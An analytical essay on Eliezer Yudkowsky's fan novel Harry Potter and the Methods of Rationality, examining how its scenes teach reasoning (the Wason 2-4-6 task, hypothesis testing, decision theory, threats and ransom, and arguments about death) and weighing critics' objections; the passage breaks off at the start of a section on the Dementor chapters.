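# Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality: its lessons, its parables and its influence

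## The story and how it teaches reasoning

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, usually shortened to HPMOR, is a fan novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher in artificial intelligence and decision theory (the study of how an agent should choose). He published it chapter by chapter on FanFiction.Net between 28 February 2010 and 14 March 2015, under the pen name Less Wrong. The name comes from LessWrong, a group blog on human rationality where he had posted a long series of essays called the Sequences. The book has 122 chapters and more than 660,000 words, and it covers a single school year.

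HPMOR takes its characters, places and spells from J. K. Rowling's Harry Potter books but changes Harry's upbringing. In Rowling's books, the orphaned Harry grows up with an aunt and uncle who dislike him. In HPMOR, his aunt Petunia married an Oxford professor, Michael Verres, and the couple adopted Harry, taught him at home and brought him up on science. So when he learns at eleven that magic exists, he already knows about controlled experiments and cognitive biases, and he wants to find out how magic works.

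At Hogwarts, the school of magic, Harry befriends Hermione Granger, the best student of their year, and Draco Malfoy, heir to a family that despises anyone without magical ancestry. He also grows attached to Professor Quirrell, who teaches defence against dark magic and thinks much as Harry does. Harry discovers a stronger form of the Patronus, the spell against the Dementors that guard the wizard prison Azkaban, and helps Quirrell free a prisoner from it. Hermione is tried for the attempted murder of Draco, Harry buys her freedom, and a troll later kills her. Quirrell is behind both the trial and her death. He is Voldemort, the dark wizard whom Harry supposedly destroyed as a baby. Voldemort uses Harry to get the Philosopher's Stone, brings Hermione back to life, makes Harry swear an Unbreakable Vow never to risk destroying the world, and orders his followers to kill him. Harry kills the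 followers and wipes Voldemort's memory. At the end of the book, Harry has the Stone and plans to use it to restore people's health and youth.

Yudkowsky told the journalist David Whelan in 2015 that he had been reading a lot of Harry Potter fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence". If pressed for a reason after the fact, he said, he would point to a setting that suits a curious thinker and that many readers already know. *More Info*, his page for the novel's website, is more openly didactic. It directs anyone who wants to know everything Harry knows to the Sequences, and it sets out a Rule of Rationalist Fiction, which says that the hero should excel by thinking in patterns that readers could in principle adopt. Many chapters are named after ideas from the Sequences, among them "Positive Bias", "Belief in Belief" and "Reductionism". Later chapters also draw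 on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how to choose when others can predict one's reasoning.

The Rule is a fair standard to hold the book to, and some scenes meet it much better than others.

### Guessing a rule from three numbers

In chapter 8 Harry meets Hermione on the school train, gives her a can of green pop and startles her into spilling it. The stain vanishes from her robes, and he challenges her to work out why. Hermione guesses that the robes have a cleaning charm. She pours a little pop on Harry's robes, watches that stain vanish too, and gives this as her answer, which is wrong. Before letting her try again, Harry sets her a puzzle from experimental psychology, the 2-4-6 task.

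Harry has written down a rule that some triples of numbers obey, and he tells Hermione that 2-4-6 is one of them. She may propose as many triples as she likes, and he answers "yes" or "no" to each until she feels sure enough to state the rule. She tries 4-6-8, 10-12-14, 1-3-5 and −3, −1, 1, gets four yeses, and says that the numbers go up by two. Harry hints that the test is harder than it looks, so she tries 2-5-8 and 10-20-30, hears "yes" again, and settles on numbers that go up by equal steps. The actual rule, written on the paper in her pocket, is three real numbers in increasing order.

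Each of Hermione's guesses was a narrower version of the true rule. Every triple that rises by equal steps also rises, so every triple that fitted her guess would get a "yes", however many she tried. She needed to try a triple that her guess forbade, such as 1-2-10, because a "yes" to that would have disproved the guess at once. Harry calls this positive bias, the habit of testing cases where an idea predicts a "yes" and neglecting those where it predicts a "no". Hermione then applies the point to the pop and asks where, on her theory, it should not vanish. She pours some on the floor and it vanishes there too, so the charm was on the drink.

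The puzzle comes from a real experiment, which Harry reports accurately. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (1960), Wason gave the same triple and hidden rule to 29 psychology undergraduates in London. Six got the rule right at their first announcement, which is the 20% that Harry quotes. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The six who succeeded tried eight triples on average before announcing a rule, against fewer than four for those who went wrong, and far more of their triples did not fit the ideas they had written down. Hermione's mistakes are also typical. "Up by two" was the most common wrong answer at the first attempt, and "equal steps" became more common at the second.

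Wason designed the task so that confirming evidence alone would almost certainly mislead, which limits what the failure rate proves. If someone's guess is too broad rather than too narrow, a test meant to confirm it can expose the mistake. Someone who believes that any rising numbers fit, when the true rule is "up by two", might try 1-5-9 and hear "no". It is still good advice to look for cases that one's idea forbids, but a bad score on this puzzle is weak evidence of how often failing to do so hurts people elsewhere. The scene teaches the lesson very well, because a reader can play along, makes the same wrong guess as the character at about the same moment, and then sees the lesson applied to a second problem.

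### Testing spells and testing blood

In Chapter 22, Harry begins his research on magic itself. According to the spell books, spells require exact words and gestures. Harry finds it absurd that a law of nature should depend on how a child pronounces "Wingardium Leviosa", and he supposes that the words work only because the caster believes in them. If so, a witch who learns a spell with an error in it should cast it as well as anyone, provided she trusts her instructions.

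To test this, Hermione learns sixteen unfamiliar prank spells. Some come with the correct instructions and others with one word or gesture changed. For others, the instructions are right but the stated effect is wrong, so she is told that a spell for a red worm makes a blue one. Harry doesn't tell her which are which, and the narration explains why with the story of Prosper-René Blondlot, a French physicist who announced a new kind of radiation, N-rays, in the early 1900s. Dozens of scientists confirmed it. Then an American, Robert Wood, secretly removed the prism from the apparatus during a demonstration, and Blondlot's assistant went on reporting all the expected results.

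Harry's idea is disproved within the first hour. "Oogely boogely" produces a glowing green bat if the caster holds three of the vowels for durations in the ratio 3 to 1 to 2. At 3 to 1 to 1 the bat does not glow, and at 3 to 2 to 1 it has no wings. Belief has some effect, since a spell fails if Hermione does not know what it does or is completely wrong about it. If she is only partly wrong, she gets the effect described in the book, not the one she expects. Harry had planned enough experiments to last until December. He concludes that on a new and confusing question, one should run the quickest test that could disprove the idea before designing anything elaborate.

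The same evening, Harry takes up a harder question with Draco, who believes that wizards have grown weaker over eight centuries because they interbreed with Muggles (people without magic) and Squibs (people from magical families who cannot cast spells). Harry asks for other explanations, but Draco cannot produce a serious one. So Harry makes him play the editor of a scientific journal who must find respectable grounds to reject a paper arguing for Draco's own view. Annoyed by the pretend author's arrogance, Draco replies that magic might be fading, a thought that frightens both boys. They write down six hypotheses, merge or set aside three, and work out what they would expect to see if each of the others were true.

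| Question | If magic is fading | If blood is weakening | If knowledge is being lost | What the boys find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are there known spells that nobody can cast any more? | Yes | Yes | No | None, but the test is inconclusive |
| Were first-year pupils' spells stronger 800 years ago? | Perhaps not, if easy spells survive longest | Probably | No | No stronger |
| How many children of two Squibs are wizards? | About a quarter | Few, and weak ones | About a quarter | 6 of 28 |
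| Have magical creatures grown weaker? | Yes | No | No | No |

The third question depends on how magic is inherited. If many genes each add a little magic, marriage with Squibs and Muggles can dilute it. Harry proposes instead that magic depends on a single gene, of which everyone has two copies. Wizards have two magical copies, Squibs one and Muggles none. Each Squib parent has an even chance of passing on the magical copy, so a quarter of the children of two Squibs should be wizards, half Squibs and a quarter Muggles. Under this model, magic cannot weaken by degrees, because a child either has both magical copies or does not.

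Yudkowsky has Harry explain all of this, and state the prediction, before he looks at the names that Draco has collected from the school's talking portraits. This order is the lesson, because it prevents Harry from fitting the theory to the data. He predicts seven wizards among the 28 children, and Draco's list has six. The dilution theory gives no specific number, which is a weakness in the design. If it predicted that one in twenty children of such couples would be wizards, six or more in 28 would occur about twice in a thousand tries, so even this small sample would be strong evidence against it.

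The conclusion that wizards are losing knowledge has less support. The boys find no direct evidence of a lost spell. A magical ban, the Interdict of Merlin, stops anyone from learning powerful spells from books, so a spell that people could no longer cast would be forgotten anyway, and the first test cannot distinguish this from a loss of knowledge alone. The boys settle on knowledge loss because it is the only explanation left on a list that they, two eleven-year-olds, wrote in a few minutes. In *HPMOR*, a 2025 interview, Yudkowsky made the general point to Gretta that people cannot hold enough possibilities in mind for the truth to be reliably among them. The scene is better at teaching readers how to reject a bad theory than how much to trust the one that remains.

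### Does Harry follow his own advice?

In the best-known hostile review of the book, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality full review*, the pseudonymous blogger su3su2u1 denies that Harry reasons well at all, complaining that he mostly solves problems by looking at them, thinking hard and knowing the answer, which is the opposite of what he preaches. On this view, the research programme starts promisingly but fades out, and Harry spends most of the book reacting to Quirrell's plans.

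The second complaint is that much of the science is wrong. When Professor McGonagall turns into a cat in chapter 2, Harry protests that she has violated conservation of energy. He says that rejecting this law destroys unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that probabilities always add up to one. su3su2u1 correctly points out that unitarity can hold without conservation of energy, which depends on the laws of physics being the same at all times.

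Yudkowsky meant Harry to be flawed. He described the character to Gretta as himself at eighteen with "all the brakes taken off", someone who charges ahead, gets some things right that others get wrong, and still makes mistakes. Some scenes show these flaws. In chapter 10 the Sorting Hat, which assigns pupils to their houses, warns Harry that others with his gifts and confidence have turned out badly. He objects that they lacked his education, and the Hat replies that he has just invented a category with only himself in it. In the bat experiment, Harry asks Hermione to keep practising in case the bat starts to glow. The narrator calls this a sin, because Harry is breaking his written procedure to escape a result he dislikes, and Hermione proposes naming the error "Harry Bias".

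This defence covers only the mistakes that the story marks as mistakes. That leaves out the physics in chapter 2, which no one in the scene corrects and which a reader without a physics degree will take on trust. The defence is also hard to reconcile with a website that recommends the Sequences to people who want to know what Harry knows. Harry is a usable guide to experimental method even when he fails, because the book explains the reasoning there. But su3su2u1 has the stronger argument about the scientific facts, which readers should check.

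Yudkowsky concedes that readers missed much of what he thought he was showing them. He had set out to give every character intelligence and aims of their own, a principle he calls "Make All the Characters Awesome". He balanced his clever hero by making the other characters stronger, where another author might have made the hero bad with people. Draco has had good training, Hermione beats Harry in every class except broomstick riding, Quirrell is an older and more evil version of Harry, and Dumbledore, the headmaster, has heard the prophecies.

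Writing characters this way also constrained the plot. Yudkowsky had planned for Harry to escape from Azkaban on a rocket he had made himself, but dropped the plan because Harry would have seen that it was suicidal. He wrote the storyline about Hermione and a society of schoolgirl heroes because he needed her later arrest to follow from her own choices.

So many private plans made the story hard to follow. Quirrell is Voldemort's host in canon too, and Yudkowsky expected readers to see through him almost at once, but many did not, and those who trusted him for a hundred chapters were also taking advice from the villain. Some readers argued that Quirrell was Harry travelling back in time, citing a passage about time-reversed matter that Yudkowsky had never intended as a clue. He told Gretta that the main thing he learned as an author from writing the book was that "you are being so much less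 clear than you think". He was speaking of plot and foreshadowing, but some of Harry's errors must also have been less clear to readers than he thought.

### The final exam

At the end of February 2015, five years after the first chapter, Yudkowsky asked his readers to solve the story's climax. Chapter 113 leaves Harry naked in a graveyard with only his wand, facing Voldemort and 36 armed followers. In a note at the end, Yudkowsky called this a final exam and gave readers 60 hours to post a way for Harry to escape immediate death. If someone posted a workable one, the story would run to its full length. Otherwise, readers would get "a shorter and sadder ending".

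Nobody would come to rescue Harry, he could use only powers he had already shown, and nothing he said could make Voldemort good. Voldemort's followers would fire if Harry raised his wand or spoke anything except Parseltongue, the language of snakes, in which it is impossible to lie. He could not count on his Time-Turner, a device for going back a few hours, to save him. Harry could think of anything that a reader could describe exactly, so a reader who proposed that he persuades Voldemort had to write what he would say.

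Readers had practised on an earlier puzzle when Chapter 80 ended with Hermione on trial and they had to guess how Harry would save her. *Methods of Rationality predictions*, a page where fans recorded their forecasts, lists the idea that he would call in debts owed by wizards who claimed that Voldemort had controlled their minds. In *Author's Notes, Ch. 81*, Yudkowsky marvelled that readers had collectively found almost every element of the solution. He also reminded them that their job was "to outwit the universe, not the author", noting that many had passed over simple answers for complicated ones or mistaken honest hints for tricks.

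The exam drew many answers, and one discussion thread ran to 508 comments. Proposals ranged from offering to destroy the Dementors to creating laser pulses out of nothing. The longer ending appeared as promised. In it, Harry keeps Voldemort talking in Parseltongue while wordlessly casting Transfiguration, a spell that turns one material into another. The spell normally changes only whole objects, but Harry has learned to change part of one. He draws a thread of spider silk, too fine to notice, from the tip of his wand and loops it around the followers' necks and Voldemort's wrists. Then he turns the silk into carbon nanotubes and pulls it tight.

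Yudkowsky came to doubt that the climax is a lesson in reasoning. On a podcast in 2020 he called it perhaps the book's largest literary flaw, because readers have to assemble facts from the story and find a creative use for them, and so it has less thematic weight than the rest. By the time he saw this he could not change it, because he had been preparing that exact solution since the book's first sentence, which describes a tiny fragment of silver glinting in the moonlight.

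Another objection, from su3su2u1, is that the answer to the exam depends on magic whose limits the book had never properly defined. This has some merit, because Harry works out how quickly he can transform a cubic millimetre only in chapter 114, and readers working on the exam had no such figure. Freethought Blogs' *Review of Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (2020) reports that many fans disliked an ending in which the villain behaves stupidly, though the reviewer admits to knowing few other readers. Voldemort did need Harry to hold a wand for the Vow, but it is harder to explain why he let Harry keep it afterwards, since the book's villain is supposed to be intelligent.

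The exam is weaker than the train scene by the standard of Yudkowsky's Rule. Hermione could pour pop on the floor and see what happened, while a reader of chapter 113 could only send in a proposal and wait for the author to judge it. The exam does give readers practice in searching for a long time under fixed constraints without giving up, which is a real skill but a small part of what the book is meant to teach.

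The final exam cannot show whether reading the book improves anyone's reasoning. The entrants chose to take part, they read one another's ideas, and one good answer among a great many was enough to pass. Letters from grateful readers would not settle the matter either, since people who dislike a 660,000-word novel seldom finish it. Settling it would require comparing readers with similar people who have not read the book, preferably with tests before and after. The tests would need new puzzles, because chapter 8 gives the answer to Wason's. *More Info* lists endorsements, press coverage and translations, but no such study.

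## Cooperation, threats and commitments

The way Harry makes decisions can change the situation he faces, because people, unlike spells, act on their guesses about what he will do. Several of the novel's best-known episodes depend on this.

In HPMOR's *Chapter 33*, Harry and Draco each command an army of first-year pupils in Quirrell's war games. Hermione's army leads on points, and the boys can overtake her only if they attack her together. But whichever boy betrays the other partway through will have an advantage in the fight that follows, and they have agreed that promises broken on the battlefield don't count. Harry recognises the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game theory puzzle that he has taught Draco. Two prisoners must each choose, without knowing the other's choice, whether to stay silent or testify against the other. Testifying takes a year off a prisoner's own sentence and adds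 two to the other's.

| Your choice | Your sentence if the other stays silent | Your sentence if the other betrays you |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 2 years | 4 years |
| Betray | 1 year | 3 years |

Each prisoner serves one year less by betraying the other, whatever the other does. But if both betray, they serve three years each, instead of the two they would have served if neither had.

Draco first answers that the Dark Lord would have killed any traitor among his followers, the Death Eaters. Harry agrees that this works, and adds that both prisoners would want a Dark Lord for that reason, much as people accept governments. Affection, honour and reputation can work too. All of these give the prisoners something to care about besides their sentences, so Harry removes them from the problem. He imagines a thoroughly selfish classmate, Pansy Parkinson, playing against a magical copy of herself,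 where neither Pansy cares what happens to the other.

Harry thinks that Pansy should still stay silent. If she betrays her copy for reasons that seem good to her, the copy will find the same reasons and betray her. Either both stay silent or both betray each other, so she is choosing between two years and three. Harry credits this view to Douglas Hofstadter, an American cognitive scientist who argued in 1983 that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, and called this "superrationality".

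### How alike is alike enough?

Real people are not exact copies of each other, so the better choice depends on the probability, p, that the other prisoner chooses the same as you. If you stay silent, you serve 2 years with probability p and 4 years otherwise, an average of 4 − 2p. If you betray, you serve 3 years with probability p and 1 year otherwise, an average of 1 + 2p. Silence is better when p is greater than 3/4. On average, it saves you a year if the other prisoner is an exact copy of you, but adds a year if their choice matches yours only half the time.

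This calculation treats your choice as evidence of what the other prisoner is doing, which philosophers call evidential decision theory. But choices can match for reasons unrelated to anyone's deliberation. Suppose the two prisoners are sisters, and a gene makes people impulsive and therefore likely to betray. Their choices will tend to match because sisters often share genes, but if one keeps quiet, that doesn't change whether the other has the gene.

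Timeless decision theory, which the chapter draws on, justifies cooperation differently. Under this theory, Pansy should choose as if she were determining the result of her reasoning wherever the same reasoning takes place. Both Pansies reason about the same problem in the same way, so if one stays silent, the other does too. The sisters share a gene but don't necessarily reason alike, so the theory gives them no such reason to cooperate. Harry includes this condition when he tells Draco to choose for everyone similar enough to "do the same thing you do for the same reasons".

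The threshold can also be stated in terms of q, the probability that the other prisoner's decision comes from the same reasoning as yours. If it does, silence saves you a year, and if it doesn't, betrayal saves you a year, so you should stay silent when q is above 1/2. This threshold is as strict as the first if a prisoner with no connection to you is as likely to talk as not. Such a prisoner will match your choice half the time by luck, so a q of 1/2 gives a p of 3/4.

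A causal decision theorist, who judges an act only by what it causes, would reject this reasoning. The other Pansy is in another cell, and nothing the first Pansy does can affect her choice. Betrayal saves the first Pansy a year whether her copy talks or stays silent. The two will act alike, and two silent Pansies do better than two traitors, but on the causal view this shows only that it is lucky to have a cooperative copy, not that cooperating is the better act.

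Causal and timeless decision theorists disagree about what Pansy should hold constant when she imagines choosing otherwise. The causal theorist holds the copy's action constant, while the timeless theorist holds constant the fact that both are doing the same reasoning. For exact copies, the timeless approach seems more sensible, since they cannot choose differently from each other. But timeless theorists still need to explain when two different minds count as doing the same reasoning, and Harry's "similar enough" does not explain this.

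Harry also makes a weaker argument. He says that if rational people really did betray one another, he would never spread that kind of rationality, because a country full of such people would fall into chaos. That is a reason to keep quiet about a conclusion, but it has no bearing on whether the conclusion is true.

Harry also mentions Newcomb's problem, without explaining it. In the usual version, a very reliable predictor offers you a closed box and an open one containing $1,000. You may take both or only the closed one. The predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it expected you to take that box alone, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Timeless decision theory recommends taking only the closed box, because the predictor worked out in advance what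 your reasoning would conclude. Harry's standard is that you should never have to regret being rational because somebody predicted you correctly. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is paying people to be irrational, and that they would commit beforehand to taking one box if this could affect the prediction.

In a note at the start of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns that its decision theory "is not the academically dominant one" and names Gary Drescher, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and himself among those developing it.

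The argument also fails to persuade Draco. He observes that Harry would want him to believe cooperation is rational. When Harry asks whether the two of them are similar enough, or know each other well enough, for the argument to apply, Draco can barely follow the question. He concludes that the answer must be no, but says "Yes". Harry is disappointed and suggests they find some other way.

Harry and Draco make their alliance work by changing the payoffs. Under Quirrell's scoring, a hit normally earns two points for the army in whose name the soldier fires, which tempts allies to steal each other's kills. But a soldier who shoots someone from the army he is fighting for costs that army a point. So before they attack Hermione's Sunshine army, both boys' armies shout "For Sunshine!" Each of her soldiers they hit now costs her a point, which helps both boys equally. One listener commenting on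 *Chapters 32 – 34* of We Want MoR, a podcast about the novel, points out that anyone who shot an ally would also be scoring for Hermione. Another stresses the shared gain from shooting her soldiers. Although a conversation in Chapter 33 makes the case for timeless decision theory, the plan relies on these incentives, and a causal decision theorist could accept it.

### A rule for a time loop

In *Chapter 17* of HPMOR, soon after he gets his Time-Turner, Harry tries to exploit his own predictability. Time travel in the story cannot change the past, because whatever a traveller does on arriving has already happened. Every history must therefore be self-consistent, and Harry hopes to use this constraint to perform computations.

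He asks a dormitory mate, Anthony Goldstein, to multiply two three-digit primes in secret and tell him the product, 181,429. In an hour's time, Harry will go back and leave himself a folded paper, which he can therefore read now. Before opening it, he settles on a rule for what he will write on the paper he sends:

1. If the paper he receives is blank, he writes "101 x 101".
2. If it has two numbers on it, he multiplies them. If the product is 181,429, he copies them out unchanged.
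3. If the product is wrong, he adds 2 to the right-hand number. Should that take it past 997, he adds 2 to the left-hand number and puts the right-hand one back to 101.
4. If the paper reads "997 x 997", he sends a blank one.

Harry receives the same piece of paper that he sends, so what he reads on it must match what he writes. Suppose it reads "101 x 103". The product is 10,403, so by his rule he writes "101 x 105". The paper would then carry two different messages, which is impossible. The same contradiction rules out a blank paper and every wrong pair. The rule covers 201,601 pairs of odd numbers, and only 397 and 457, in either order, would lead him to write the same pair he read. Harry would get the factors without anyone having searched for them. He expects the trick to work for any problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a password or a lock combination.

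Harry unfolds the paper and reads "DO NOT MESS WITH TIME", written in slightly shaky handwriting. Shaken, he copies the message and sends it back in time.

This history is as consistent as the one he wanted. His rule covered only a blank paper or a pair of numbers, but in this story's universe he could receive something else. The outcome depends on what Harry would actually do on reading each possible message, including the ones he never thought of. A message that frightens him into copying it produces a consistent loop, just as the correct factors do. Nobody composes the warning, since Harry writes it only because he has read it. Later that day he sees the mistake and wonders how this loop came about from "a rather large space of possibilities".

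Harry could have closed this gap with a fifth step, such as writing "101 x 101" in response to anything unexpected, if he could trust himself to follow it with shaking hands. Other gaps would remain, since Anthony might get the multiplication wrong, somebody might take the paper, or Harry might fall ill before he could send it. Consistency rules out contradictory histories, but it does not determine which of the remaining histories occurs, and some of those may be disasters.

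The episode also shows how hard it is to precommit, or bind oneself in advance to a course of action. Harry abandoned his resolution at the first surprise. The warning could appear only because he was someone who would give in to it, and many of the threats people make likewise depend on the target being someone who would give in.

### The ransom and the trial

In Chapter 80 of HPMOR, Hermione stands trial before the Wizengamot, the ruling assembly of magical Britain, for trying to murder Draco. Someone has given her false memories of the attack, so she confesses under truth serum. Draco's father, Lucius Malfoy, demands ten years in Azkaban. Harry warns Lucius against making an enemy of him, and some of the assembly laugh, because a threat from a schoolboy with no vote carries little weight.

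Lucius believes that Dumbledore murdered his wife, Narcissa, and offers to spare Hermione if Dumbledore confesses to it in public. Dumbledore's face twists, and he says no. Lucius replies that he knew Dumbledore would refuse and wanted the assembly to see it.

Harry then saves Hermione himself, in chapter 81, by giving up a debt the Malfoys owe his family and promising 100,000 Galleons (gold coins), about two and a half times what he has. Readers following the story discussed the bargain, and the Dementor that Harry frightens in the courtroom, in bogdanb (2012), *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality discussion thread, part 13*.

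Dumbledore thinks the payment was a terrible mistake, and in chapter 82 he explains why. During the war, Voldemort's side held his brother Aberforth to ransom, also for 100,000 Galleons. Paying would have enriched them and shown that kidnapping worked. Dumbledore refused, and Aberforth died. From then on, Dumbledore weighed his followers against one another to decide whom to risk and whom to sacrifice.

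A kidnapper's incentives show why refusing to pay can work. Suppose he gains g if the victim pays, loses c if he carries out the threat, and expects payment with probability q. The threat is worth making if qg is greater than (1 − q)c, that is, if q exceeds c/(c + g). If a ransom is worth 100,000 Galleons to him and the trouble and danger of a killing are as bad as losing 25,000, he will not threaten anyone he thinks is less than 20% likely to pay. A person known never to pay should therefore receive few demands.

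But if the kidnapper loses nothing by killing the hostage, c is zero and even a slight hope of payment makes the threat worthwhile. If he would enjoy the killing, a reputation for refusing to pay can't protect the hostage. So Dumbledore also had to make sure that an enemy like Voldemort would lose something by carrying out a threat. When Narcissa Malfoy appeared to have burned to death, Dumbledore let the Death Eaters believe that he had killed her, and confessed to it when speaking to Lucius. The Death Eaters then stopped attacking his followers' families.

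Dumbledore was bluffing, as Narcissa turns up alive at the end of the novel. Such a bluff can deter as well as a real killing, with far fewer deaths, but the bluffer has to keep it up. At the trial, Dumbledore could not clear himself without revealing that he had never carried out the reprisal. His reputation for ruthlessness may have saved many families, but it also left him facing a man who wanted revenge and would not listen to him. Hermione, who had agreed to none of this, would have suffered some of the consequences.

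None of this requires timeless decision theory. A causal decision theorist could approve of Dumbledore's refusal because it preserves his war chest and affects what his enemies expect next time. The theories disagree about a final threat that nobody else will hear about, when giving in would do less harm than refusing. The causal theorist gives in unless something binds him, while the timeless theorist refuses because a person who reasons that way is less likely to be threatened at all.

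Harry reaches the same position in the graveyard, in chapter 114. When Voldemort promises to torture everyone he loves, Harry replies that he disregards all such threats, because Voldemort makes them only in the expectation that he will respond. He asks for an offer instead, and Voldemort soon promises to treat Harry's friends kindly if Harry agrees to die. Because nobody can lie in Parseltongue, Harry can have his refusal believed without first letting a hostage die, which Dumbledore could not do. Harry says game theory tells him to ignore threats, but this is too simple. Game theorists do advise ignoring a threat that the other side would have no reason to carry out, but for many threats the other side does have a reason.

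A policy of refusing to pay cannot prevent a threat that does not depend on the hope of payment, and Lucius's threat was of this kind. He told the assembly that he wanted only vengeance and would not sell his son's blood debt at any price, so he would have sent Hermione to Azkaban even if he had been certain that nobody would pay. Harry was closer to buying something from an unwilling seller than to giving in to a blackmailer, which is a good answer to the charge that he rewarded extortion. It does not answer Dumbledore's worry about the audience, because everyone in the hall learned what Harry would give up for Hermione, and the next enemy might be looking for that information.

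### What is a life worth?

The trial chapters share the title "Taboo Tradeoffs", a phrase from Philip Tetlock, an American psychologist and co-author of *Taboo Trade-Offs, Relational Framing, and the Acceptability of Exchanges*. Tetlock studies how people react when someone weighs something sacred to them, such as a life, against something ordinary, such as money. In his best-known example, a hospital administrator can spend a million dollars on a transplant for one sick boy or keep it for the hospital's other needs. People condemn an administrator who keeps the money. They also think less of one who saves the boy after long thought than of one who does so at once, as if even considering the question were a betrayal. When the choice is between two sick boys, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, people respect an administrator who deliberates for a long time.

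The case against this reaction is that the million dollars could also save lives. Suppose a hospital spends it on a treatment that saves one patient and turns down another that would save ten for the same sum. It could save nine more people by moving the money. The hospital can no longer improve its budget this way once a little more money would save about the same number of lives wherever it was spent. Such a budget implies a price per life, even if nobody has written it down. Margin Notes, a website summarising Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, adds that regulators who refuse to name a price protect some lives at enormous cost and ignore other risks, though it offers no figures. Yudkowsky has told a story, without a citation, about a government agency that rejected a cost-effective safety measure because nobody could put a dollar value on human life.

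Dumbledore came to see his brother's ransom as a tragic trade-off instead of a taboo one. Once he considered what the money would do, he was weighing Aberforth against the people who would die if the war went badly.

The argument proves less than it seems to. The price is the rate at which someone with a limited budget trades money for lives. It doesn't measure what a person is worth or establish whether selling a person is permissible. The argument also depends on the aim being to save as many lives as possible, whoever they are. Harry can consistently value Hermione far above a stranger, but he then can't claim to treat everyone alike. His gold also wasn't about to save anyone else. The comparison counts against Harry only if Dumbledore can name a better use for the 100,000 Galleons, and his best candidate is funding a war that had not yet resumed.

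Harry defends his choice by appealing to what love demands. He reminds Dumbledore that Voldemort gave his mother the chance to walk away, telling her that dying in front of the cradle would not save her baby. Harry had often thought she should have taken it, since at least one of them would then have lived. After watching Hermione in chains, he understands why his mother could not step aside. That explains his choice better than it justifies it, because Dumbledore loved his brother too. But Dumbledore's policy also needs a justification beyond the single case, and for this he relies on a forecast that each refusal will spare more people later than it harms now. He could be fairly confident of that in the middle of a war, with an enemy who kept taking hostages. He had much less evidence for it at Hermione's trial, where the harm was certain and the future blackmailers were still hypothetical.

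## Death and dangerous knowledge

In chapter 39 of HPMOR, months before they argue over Hermione's ransom, Harry and Dumbledore quarrel about whether death is bad. Dumbledore asks why dark wizards fear death so much, and Harry sides with the dark wizards, saying that fearing death makes as much sense as fearing a monster with poisonous fangs. Dumbledore, who is 110, would not hasten his death or refuse it when it comes. He wouldn't mind living to 150, but he thinks 200 years would be too many and doesn't want to outlive all his friends.

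Harry answers that he wants to live one more day, and that tomorrow he will still want to live one more day. He concludes that he wants to live forever, and calls this "proof by induction on the positive integers". Induction proves a statement for every positive whole number by showing that it holds for 1, and that if it holds for any number, it also holds for the next.

### Does wanting tomorrow mean wanting forever?

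Harry says that he wants to live one more day, and that whenever he wants this, he will want it again the next day. If he is right, then every day he will want to live one more day. But this doesn't show that he now wants to live forever, as he claims. A guest at a good party may want to stay another ten minutes every time she looks at the clock, without ever wanting the party to go on forever.

The second step is also a prediction about Harry's future state of mind, which mathematics can't guarantee. If someone who wants to see tomorrow has a 99.99% chance of wanting the same thing the next day, the chance that this continues unbroken for fifty years is only about 16%. People do recover from despair, so one break need not be final, but the proof assumes that no break ever happens.

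Harry adds that anyone who doesn't want to live forever must want to die. Dumbledore is a counterexample, since he wants neither to die today nor to live forever. A person might also want to live only as long as she still wants to. Harry's argument supports this more modest wish quite well. If Dumbledore is still enjoying his students' company on the eve of his 200th birthday, it is hard to see why he should want to die the next morning.

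The Greek philosopher Epicurus would have rejected Harry's premise that death is bad. He held that everything good or bad lies in sensation, which death ends. Death is absent while we exist, and we no longer exist once it comes, so it cannot harm us. The usual reply, which the philosopher Thomas Nagel gave in his 1970 essay *Death*, is that death harms people by depriving them of good things they would otherwise have had. Harry's plans for eternity include a grandchild's birthday party on the Moon and a reunion to watch the Sun go out. An Epicurean can answer that a dead Harry won't be there to miss them. But the Epicurean then has trouble explaining how a painless murder harms its victim, and most people would sooner give up Epicurus's premise than accept that the victim isn't harmed.

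Dumbledore could make a better case with an argument from the philosopher Bernard Williams. *The Makropulos Case* (1973) discusses a character from a play who has been 42 for three hundred years and is bored with everything. Williams argued that an endless life would either become tedious or change a person so much that she would have no reason to look forward to it now. Harry tells Dumbledore that life is not a list of things to finish, and that if he drops his plans it will be because he has found something better. This answers the worry about boredom by accepting that he will change, which leaves Williams's second objection. But people change a lot in ordinary lives too, and few think a child has no reason to care about being alive at seventy.

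Harry also suspects that people praise death because they can't avoid it. If everyone had to endure a blow on the head with a truncheon once a month, he says, philosophers would discover all sorts of benefits in it, but nobody who had escaped the blows would ask to start. In 2006, the Oxford philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord published a related "reversal test". Under this test, people who oppose a change in one direction must say whether they would welcome a change in the other, and if not, why the present level happens to be best. This is a good challenge to Dumbledore, though he could answer with reasons that don't come up in the scene, such as the risk of tyrants who never die.

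Much of the quarrel is about facts. Dumbledore expects to rejoin the people he has lost, and he offers as evidence ghosts and the Resurrection Stone, which is said to call back the dead. Harry replies that brain damage can take away a person's speech, which would be odd if a soul could talk with no brain at all. He also points out that wizards mourn as though the dead were gone for good. He proposes using the Stone to ask a dead person something that the user doesn't know but could check afterwards. Nobody can run the test, because the Stone has been missing for centuries. If Dumbledore is right, death is a temporary separation, and his calm about it is reasonable.

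Harry later accepts part of what Dumbledore told him, that dark wizards run from death rather than love life. Voldemort has more than a hundred horcruxes, objects that let him survive the death of his body, but none protects him from losing his memory. In chapter 122 Harry concludes that Voldemort wanted immortality only out of fear, and that this fear caused his mistakes. Harry still thinks death is terrible, but he no longer defends the way dark wizards fear it.

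### The Dementor and the True Patronus

In chapters 43 to 46, Yudkowsky gives death a physical form. Quirrell persuades Dumbledore to let first-year pupils practise the Patronus against a caged Dementor. The charm requires a happy thought, and in *Chapter 43* Harry uses the memory of his father buying him books for school. His wand movements are perfect, but nothing happens. Hermione can't do it either. In the library they read that Godric Gryffindor, one of the school's founders and a great hero, never managed it.

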